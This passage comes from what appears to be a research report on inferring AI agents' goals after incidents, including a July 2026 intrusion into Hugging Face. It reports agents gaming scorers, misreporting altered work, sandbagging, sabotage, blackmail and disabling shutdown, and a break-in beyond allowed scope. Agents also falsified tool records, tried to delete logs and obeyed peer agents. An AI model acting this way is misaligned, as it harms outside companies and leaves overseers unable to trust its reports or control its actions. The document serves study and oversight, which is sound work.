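If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer type errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. This result alone doesn't rule out other causes, because a model that tried to fix the errors, got lost and gave up would also do better with fewer of them. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said to leave the errors unfixed when asked what someone else should do in the same situation, but it never did. Together, the two results make a good case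 that Kimi was avoiding work that it knew the task required.

The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew the user would disapprove, which would make the workaround a misaligned action. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, where a broad review would catch a workaround that a narrow one would miss. They expected a model that was hiding something to choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest fix. Kimi never showed this pattern. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong.

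They were right to be cautious, because Kimi may have recognised the choice as a test, misunderstood the two options, or been willing to cut corners but not to conceal it. The sample can also be too small. At a rate of 13%, 100 runs produce about 13 workarounds, and if none of those 13 runs chose the narrow review, the true rate of choosing it could still be as high as 21%. The review test also doesn't measure whether the model expected the user to come to agree with its approach. A model that calls its approach more proper than the user's has noticed that the two differ, but whether it acted against the user's wishes depends on that expectation.

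A model can also mislead its user without showing any sign of planning to. *Why do models task game* describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. In one run, the model twice undid changes that altered the charts. Later it noted that the automatic checks wouldn't catch such a change, made one, and marked the work as ready. Its summary reported the improved speed but not the altered charts. When models misrepresent their work like this, the reasoning just before the report often contains only a remark that it is time to summarise. An investigator who took the absence of scheming in the reasoning as a sign of honesty would misjudge such a run.

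The same study found that DeepSeek's shortcuts depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success would earn points. A fixed habit wouldn't vary with those beliefs. This fits a broader finding in *Model Incrimination* that the most capable models are strategic when they exploit a task's scoring, while weaker models aren't.

Nobody yet knows how often these methods reach the right verdict. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes testing them on two models that perform the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake, to see whether an investigator can show that the first acted knowingly without wrongly concluding the same about the second. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment task. One model had instructions to send money to an address that differed from a friend's by a single letter. The other was trying to repay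 the friend, but the researchers had edited its records so that the lookalike address appeared to be correct. Both transcripts end with the same payment, but only the first model knew that the money was going to the wrong person.

### A warning read as an instruction

In another of the paper's cases, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took a mathematics test. Documentation in the environment described what would happen to the model's deployment if it scored too well. R1 often did worse than it could. It had often read the documentation as an instruction to underperform, though its behavior looks like self-protection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that this happens because models learn to act as agents in training environments where most of what they see is relevant to the task, so a surprising document may look to them like part of the assignment.

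*Why Did My Model Do That*, an earlier post from the same project, also applied the confusion explanation to OpenAI's o3. A commenter writing as an author of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* disputes this, welcoming the experiments but considering them inaccurate for o3. According to the comment, an appendix to that paper had already examined innocent explanations and found that they could not fully account for the behaviour. When o3 graded its own transcripts, it concluded that obviously nobody would believe it had merely been confused.

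That last piece of evidence is weak, because a model grading a transcript afterwards is a separate run with no special access to what happened in the earlier one. The commenter's other objection, that investigators shouldn't extrapolate from one model to another, is stronger. The earlier post supports it. Its lead authors, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, found that R1 was deceptive in a different environment to stay consistent with behaviour they had written into its history. None of the other models they studied did this.

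The two sides may also disagree less than it seems. "Not fully explained by confusion" still allows that confusion explains some of o3's low scores. To find out how much, a researcher could tell o3 that the documentation is background and not an instruction, without changing the consequences of a high score. Any remaining underperformance would need another explanation. The commenter expects reasoning models to get away with seeming confused more often in future. If that's right, investigators should be slower to accept confusion as an explanation just because the model seems confused in the transcript.

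### When one edit changes several things

A re-run is informative if the investigator knows what her edit changed. Singh and Kroiz show how difficult this can be with a test in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to surveil a population in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model warned the investors by adding its concerns to the email. It never added a warning when the researchers replaced the surveillance content with something mundane.

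The researchers then removed possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. Edits aimed at legal worries or at protecting the investors each changed the rate by roughly 10 percentage points. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives at once.

Some influences showed up only after the researchers had removed other motives. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but in one version that combined it with those removals, the rate fell from 18% to 13%. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three, so detecting such interactions takes many runs.

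This is the same problem as with the clean-up job, where either the job or the agent's command was enough to delete the folder. If the agent wanted the space and also wanted the records gone, removing either reason alone might not change how often it deletes the folder. The engineer would then wrongly rule out both reasons, so she also has to remove them together.

Only changing the email's recipient revealed that the model's disclosure rate followed the recipient's financial stake in the company. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when writing to the board, but in 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to the company's landlords. A model moved only by ethical concern should have been more willing to tell the regulator. The model's own explanations did little to clarify its motives, because it endorsed many at once, and the ethical one was not the one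 it cited most.

Careless edits cause other problems. An investigator may remove a sentence about surveillance but miss another that implies it. Or she may remove all mention of surveillance but unintentionally make the document shorter and less alarming.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) keeps its edits narrow. It uses three versions of one task with the same assigned goal, the same simulated mailbox, the same eight tools and the same option to refuse:

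- The prompt shows the messages and states that a certain harmful action is the only way to preserve the goal.
- The prompt shows the messages, but the model has to work out the harmful action for itself.
- The messages are unopened, so the model also has to find and read them.

A model that does harm when it is given the messages, but not when it has to open them, may be just as willing to do harm as a model that does so in both cases, but less thorough about reading. The harmful action also requires an identifier that appears only in the messages, so a model that takes the action can't be excused on the grounds that it never received the relevant facts.

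The same experiments show why someone should read a sample of the transcripts. A language model judged whether each run had ended in harm, and in a few runs it counted a polite request as a threat. If an edit makes an agent both politer and safer, errors like that can hide the improvement in safety.

### Behaviour that disappears when the prompt is clearer

Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined a test in which models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when the prompt told them not to. This looked like self-preservation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the two researchers found that the models were confused about whether to follow the instruction to complete the problems or the conflicting instruction to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority.

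Compliance after a single clarifying sentence is added to the prompt is strong evidence against a robust drive to survive, because such a drive should not give way so easily. It is weaker evidence that the original behaviour was innocent. An agent that wants to finish its problems and doesn't much care whether the user wants it stopped can treat conflicting instructions as permission to continue. The clearer prompt removes that excuse, so this agent would start to comply, just as a confused one would. An investigator could try to distinguish them by keeping the original wording and giving the agent a quick way to ask which instruction comes first, which a confused agent has a reason to do and an agent that benefits from the ambiguity has a reason to avoid.

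The same objection applies to a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would help an older model solve mathematics problems in general. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the harness required it to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, the model stopped. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. But the requirement also repeats the rule every turn and gives the model reason to think someone will read what it writes, so a model that had been cheating knowingly might stop too.

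Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to analyse its situation. Both versions included a threat of deletion, so the fall shows only how much the instruction contributed when that threat was present. Two further versions would help, one with the instruction but no threat and one with neither. If the rate stayed near 86% with the instruction but no threat, survival could hardly be the motive. If it fell to almost nothing, the instruction would have worked by drawing the model's attention to the threat.

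Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), the team behind the original blackmail tests, have since taken up the question of motive in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They write that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in those tests. For new cases, they ask whether the model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict with its operator and went ahead. They look at what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote and how it behaved in similar runs.

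One case shows the limits of evidence from similar runs. GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a fictional company mislead his investors and removed the record of a payment to the founder, without ever writing that this was fraud. In a similar run, it recognised that the notice to investors would misstate how much money was available and refused to send it. The model was therefore able to see the problem, which makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the first run but doesn't establish that the model saw the problem there.

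Sometimes a re-run can't settle whether a model misbehaved, because people disagree about what the right action was. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures which features of an environment make models misbehave. Its researchers concede that four of their environments are ambiguous. In one, a well-meaning model might reasonably pass information to the authorities. The researchers repeated their analysis without these four, and they note that one of their results depended heavily on a single environment.

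### When the model suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and an investigator's copy of a server can be easy to recognise. Singh and Kroiz distinguish between a model noticing only that its surroundings are artificial and one that also works out which behaviour the test is measuring. The second case damages an experiment more, because the model can then change that behaviour. In the investor email test, Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but it warned the investors about as often in those runs as in the others.

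Lynch and colleagues made the same comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working on a fictional research project that it had objected to. It secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. In 12 runs it wrote that it might be in a test, and it secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the 8 runs where it didn't mention a test. There were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference. The researchers also found it striking that the only model to sabotage the project repeatedly in secret was the one that most often suspected a test.

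Comparisons like these depend on what the model wrote. If it recognised a test but didn't say so, the researchers counted that run among those where it suspected nothing, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Lindner and colleagues, who found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took the action on purpose. An investigator who assumes that models hide their faults during tests would take such a run as clear evidence of bad intentions, but the model may have been playing the part it thought the test called for. Changing the setting can help distinguish these explanations. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and changing the prompt rarely stopped it, but most of the cheating stopped when its opponent was a human. That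 suggests the model had treated the puzzles as harmless, although it might also have expected a person to object.

The engineer's safest course is to make each copy of the server as ordinary as the original. She should also look for evidence from the night of the incident, when there was no experiment for the agent to recognise.

### Re-running a real incident

Anthropic has now applied these methods to the break-ins its models carried out during security tests. In July 2026 it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe their real targets were simulated. It withdrew that reading in a later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

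The most important experiments concern Claude Mythos 5, which had published a harmful software package while insisting that the internet it was using was a simulation. If the model kept going because of that belief, evidence against the belief should have made it stop. Anthropic restarted the run from two early points, added signs to the tool results that the systems were either real or fake, and let the model continue for five turns.

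Just before the model committed to publishing the package, signs of a real system increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

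Anthropic concludes that knowing it might cause real harm was not enough to deter the model, and calls this recklessness. Another result casts some doubt on this. Asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of the runs with signs of a real system and 10% of the unedited runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The edits may have changed what the model wrote about its target more than what it believed, in which case the experiment only partly changed the belief. Even so, a model that writes that its target may well be real and continues without checking is at least careless.

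Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but the history led it to read the same evidence differently. Answers to third-person questions, such as the one in the Kimi case, may therefore not show what the agent believed, because an outside copy can correctly answer a question that the agent gets wrong forty calls into its task.

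The effect of history also showed up when Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The starting point of a re-run can therefore determine its result. If the engineer restarts her agent just before it deletes the audit folder, she is testing an agent that has already deleted many other folders. If she restarts it from the beginning, she is testing whether it would get into that position. She should do both and report the results separately.

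Re-runs also changed how the other models' behaviour could be interpreted. The unreleased research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, which looked like good evidence of an honest mistake. When Anthropic repeated that part of the run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew to be real, but it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This supports the explanation that it thought it had permission, although it had almost never questioned whether it did.

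Anthropic acknowledges limits to these experiments. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between versions more than any single percentage. The edited runs also carried over the harmful steps the original model had already taken. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its interpretation.

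### What has to be saved

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for a re-run. To repeat a decision closely, an investigator also needs the exact model version, its sampling settings, the tool descriptions, the harness, and the text as the model received it, including any summary that had replaced older material. In the Mythos 5 run, the model's readiness to admit real-world harm jumped from close to zero to about 40% after one such summary. If the model had only a summary, a re-run that uses the complete history may test an agent with different beliefs.

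Saving the server's state at several points in a run also makes rare behaviour more practical to study. DeepSeek V4 Pro knowingly submitted altered charts in 2 of 77 runs. At that rate, an investigator would need about 114 complete runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 1,800 runs of each version to detect reliably that an edit had halved the rate. She needs far fewer if she can restart from a point where the model is already considering the shortcut. She can also restart a long run from its middle, see whether the bad action is already likely there, and keep halving the remaining stretch until she finds the turn that made it likely.

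Live services are a bigger obstacle, because a website may have changed since the incident and investigators cannot repeat an attack on a real company. They can instead use a language model to generate plausible replies, as Anthropic did in its re-runs. The model can respond to anything the agent tries, but an inconsistent reply may reveal to the agent that the service is simulated. A simulator with fixed rules always gives the same response to the same action, but it can handle only actions that its designer expected.

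Neither substitute can fully reproduce an incident when the main question is whether the agent believed its surroundings were real. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this case, so the experiment can't show whether they would have acted against a real target.

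The gap between 80% and 30% also shows that an investigator can be misled if she re-runs an incident with a successor because the original model is gone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes fingerprinting methods that can establish whether one model derives from another, but closely related models may still behave quite differently. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the weights of every model that has run as an agent, including early versions that it never released. One of Anthropic's four incidents, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and came to light only in August.

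The engineer can't keep a copy of a model that she rents from a provider. She can record which version ran that night, save the server and the transcript, and run her most informative tests before the provider updates or retires the model.

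## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research then tried to determine the agents' goals. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't re-run it under changed conditions and had to infer its goals from messages, tool calls and reasoning text.

### From an unsolvable task to a break-in

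OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are broken, because the weakness doesn't let anyone in. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

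Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place to leave a request for help where other agents would see it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One of these agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and about 700 took part in the attack that followed.

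The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

### Linking the messages to the agents

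When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it, as Willison notes. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own systems three days later. They then found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

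This is better evidence than the traffic patterns that linked OpenAI to the posts on the German wiki, because two companies had found the same details separately. It showed whose agents were responsible, but to learn which agent had done what, the investigators needed to match the messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for the runs with the most incriminating signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, of which they could trace only 3 to an agent in their set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

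OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, one for every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board's location. With the earlier set, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought. They drew another 100 messages and had an AI system search the transcripts for the origin of each. It found the exact tool call that wrote the message in 93 cases. In 6 more, it found the agent responsible but not the call, often because part of the transcript was missing.

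From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is reasonable, because if those agents had written only 95%, a sample with at most one miss would have come up about 4% of the time. The transcripts are a less complete record of what those agents did. Finding 93 of 100 calls is consistent with the transcripts containing anywhere from about 86% to 97% of the agents' calls, and the investigators put the figure at a little over 90%.

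A sample from the board can't include anything that was never posted there or had already been removed. Some agents exchanged files through outside services. By 19 July, agents had gained permissions that would have made it fairly easy to delete messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful deletions.

The investigators also had to check that each name on the board belonged to a single agent. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Several agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys to prove who wrote them. Only 429 messages were signed, so the investigators relied mainly on the transcripts, which showed that a name usually belonged to one agent. In AISI's incident, by contrast, later agents had taken over accounts that an earlier one created.

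### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

The first public accounts gave a simple motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation the same day. A week later, Fortune (2026) drew on Hugging Face's report and again described agents looking for answers in the company's datasets.

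This was a natural conclusion because the agents had downloaded private files from a related security benchmark, as they might if they were trying to cheat. But the transcripts made the explanation much less convincing, because they showed that within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there, more than a day before anyone found the Hugging Face credentials.

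The agents kept going because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. It led them to believe that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by another route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had already produced.

Their behaviour makes sense only in light of this false belief. Goal inference has to take it into account, just as the engineer has to know whether her agent thought the audit folder was a cache. "Wanting the solution" can also mean two things here. An agent might have wanted the flag itself, or it might have wanted a worked example of how to reach the flag by the intended route. The board's activity fits these goals unequally well:

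| What agents on the board did | If they wanted the flag | If they wanted a worked example | If they wanted to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went on looking for ways to cheat when they could already produce any flag | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Built easier versions of the programs they had to attack | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
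| Ended their own runs to learn how scoring worked | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Took private benchmark files from Hugging Face | Likely | Likely | Likely |

The warnings to newcomers are especially informative. In them, agents called anyone who had seen the flag too early "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to detect where it first appeared in the transcript. An agent that was after the answer would not avoid seeing it. Many agents were also sure that their task was impossible, which would mean that no worked example existed. The theft of the benchmark files is the only row that fits all three goals, although it seemed to reveal the motive.

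The reasoning text points the same way. The investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and tag every motive that each one expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
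| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags carefully. They also note that the two motives overlap, since an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts because they would show how the scorer had treated them. The exact percentages therefore matter less than their agreement with the behaviour in the first table, which doesn't depend on the tags.

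The timing of the end of the attack adds little evidence about the agents' goals. One of the board's main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs under attack, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Goal inference would predict this, because an agent should give up an action that no longer serves its supposed goal. But this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of budget. A large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs.

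The two accounts agree that the agents' final goal was to pass the test, but they conflict over how the attack was supposed to help. OpenAI still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions in its technical report of 26 August. That may be right for perhaps a third of the agents, but the investigators' explanation fits most of them better.

The difference affects what a developer should expect. If Hugging Face had held no solutions, an agent trying to steal answers would have had no reason to attack it, but an agent curious about the scorer still would have. Telling the agents truthfully that nobody would check their method might have prevented the attack, though they would then have cheated by submitting the flags.

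### What the agents knew

Early coverage also suggested that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing. Fortune wrote that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Carreira's description may well be accurate, but an agent can avoid doing damage and still know that it has no permission to be in a system. The task instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and said that any other approach would fail. In their reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond these instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

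Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, whereas Claude Mythos 5 had convinced itself that its targets were simulated. But the finding comes from AI searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. Even if the searches made no errors, up to about 10% of agents could still have believed they had permission if 30 transcripts were searched, and up to 26% if only 10 were.

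For the agents that did recognise the limits, the break-in was a misaligned action. They intended it as a way to pass the test, whether or not they wished Hugging Face harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Such concerns stopped very few agents. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% joined it, some only briefly. This shows that nearly all the agents already cheating together were willing to join an attack on an outside company. It doesn't show how often the model would attack a company in general, because these agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that had received ExploitGym tasks, and they had already found the board and stayed there, mostly to cheat.

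The exceptions show that the agents were capable of objecting:

- One agent recognised another's work as malicious and decided to stay out of it.
- One held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on using stolen credentials.
- One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, and the first agent obeyed.

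The agent that cast the veto appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and later provided a way into the company's servers. It evidently had some limits on what it would do, but strangely they did not rule out helping with the intrusion.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some reported to the message board instead. Several of these agents had just described what they saw as a breach or as unsanctioned, which makes it less likely that they failed to alert a human because they thought they were acting properly and had nothing to report.

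### Requests from other agents

The board may have changed what the agents thought they were supposed to do. They received a stream of requests and assignments there, which they may have taken for instructions. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and the research model had extra training in working with other agents. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes learned to communicate through improvised channels when that tool was switched off during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. An agent trained this way might treat a message from a peer much like one from a user.

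Some of the agents' reasoning supports this. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective." Another noted that the board had not prohibited a certain use of stolen credentials and concluded that it could proceed. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work, directly or through others, from a single organiser.

But for most agents, being told to join the attack was not the reason they joined. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the motive study mentioned an assignment. Agents also bargained over requests, put them off and sometimes refused them, which they would be less likely to do with a user's instructions. One reasoned that the board was risky because nothing in its task told it to help the others. The agents that wrote about what "the user" had authorised still distinguished the user from their peers.

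Requests probably made the attack easier to join and justify, without convincing most agents that they had permission. A direct test would give an agent the same news about Hugging Face once as a request from a peer and once as a note containing no request. If agents joined far more often after the request, obedience would explain much of the attack. If the rates were similar, the chance to learn about the scorer was probably enough reason to join.

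### One agent's goal and the group's

Each agent began with its own task, but on the board many worked on projects that could help only others. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use it. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that simply took advantage of the others' work. This behavior could suggest that the group had its own goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and that its members served that goal.

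The sacrifices are weaker evidence for this than they look. Most of the volunteers they describe thought they were poisoned or were close to the end of their budget, so they had little to lose. Suppose an agent gives another agent's success a weight w, where 1 means that it cares about the other's success as much as its own. It should volunteer if

w × (expected gain to the others) > (its own chance of passing)

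Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experiment would raise each of 300 other agents' chances of passing by 0.1 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.3 passes. Let w be how much an agent cares about another agent's pass relative to its own. A poisoned agent with a 2% chance of passing should volunteer if w is above 0.02 / 0.3, or about 0.07. An agent with a 60% chance should volunteer only if w is above 2. A mild inclination to help is therefore enough to explain why poisoned agents gave up their runs.

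The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer helped the group as long as it had little to lose by doing so. It had prepared its own experiment but cancelled it shortly before submitting its work, when the stakes were higher. It was more than 90% confident that its flag was correct and estimated a more than 10% risk that the experiment would spoil its result.

Assuming a shared goal still helps predict what the board as a whole would do. The group responded to the effects of its actions, as tests of agency require. When one agent showed that it could read private files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. When a volunteer's run ended for good during another experiment, the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The work could also outlast the agent that started it. The board's founder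 passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

However, the group planned poorly. Agents overwrote one another's files, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. No agent was in charge of everything. The newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face.

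A developer has to address both the group's coordination and the behavior of individual agents. Cutting off the channel would have prevented the large projects, several of which a lone agent could not have carried out, but it would not have removed the agents' willingness to cheat. The board's founder had spent hours looking for a way to cheat before posting its first message. In another system, each agent could follow its instructions faithfully and the harm could come only from how their actions combine. A developer can't attribute a group's goal to each member without checking that member's transcript.

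### Falsified tool records

The agents also damaged the evidence by developing ways to falsify the record of their tool calls, to make it look to the scorer as though they had reached their flags properly. An agent could appear to run one command while running another, or replace the real result with prepared text. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one of them, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

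All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. A skilful falsification would also be harder to notice. The investigators doubt they missed a large one, because they would have expected to see medium-sized attempts too, and they saw none.

Agents also tried to delete earlier log entries, but the investigators' transcripts came from logs the agents could not reach. The investigators found no successful deletion up to 13 July. They did not examine the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

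OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That claim is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts that contain false results, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators.

Tool records are normally better evidence than an agent's own account. Here the reasoning text helped expose false tool records, because agents described their tests as they carried them out and celebrated when they worked. A search for agents trying to manipulate their chain of thought found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it, although at least one wondered whether it would. If future agents expect someone to read their reasoning, investigators may no longer be able to use it to check tool records.

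The known falsifications hardly affect the conclusion about motive, which rests more on messages and reasoning than on the results of particular commands. They would matter much more to someone trying to establish exactly what a single agent did to a server, and that person would also need Hugging Face's own logs.

Whenever the agents gave a reason for the tampering, it was to trick the automated scorer. They also often planned how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by people. This might mean that they did not want to deceive people, or that they never expected a person to look.

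### An AI system as investigator

The investigators could not have read all this material in their six days at OpenAI's offices, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also more than the investigators could check.

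Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent overlooked a large part of the data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the falsified tool records, which surfaced only in a later search for tampering.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that made the change sound like harmless testing. The analysis agent did not say clearly that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. It reasoned that the other agents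 on the board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analyst was lying. But GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had slanted its reports in the other agents' favour. Reading about so much cooperation between agents might have made this more likely.

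Because of this bias, the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans most needs a second check, since a sympathetic reader would tend to overlook deception. OpenAI's own monitoring had found no notable attempts to deceive humans, but that work was unfinished. A sympathetic reader might also exaggerate how impressive and well organised the group was. The finding that agents knew the attack was out of scope is safer, because it counts against them and the investigators could confirm it by reading the quotations.

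A model from a different developer could reread a sample of the transcripts and flag disagreements for people to settle. It might share some of the analyst's blind spots, but it would not be reviewing the conduct of its own copies. The investigators could also mix in a few transcripts they had already read closely, to measure how often the analyst described a malicious action as innocent.

### Questions left outside the investigation

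The investigators could not question the research model that carried out most of the attack. According to an update to OpenAI's first statement, the company had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from running the most useful experiment, telling the agents that the scorer never reads transcripts and seeing whether they still attack Hugging Face. OpenAI kept the model, so somebody could still run this test in a sealed environment.

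In a related experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions that it uses in its products. The harness and instructions changed together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

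OpenAI also limited the period and the questions. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. Wijk and colleagues list the following as out of scope:

- the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents attacked other targets for reasons unconnected with Hugging Face
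- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
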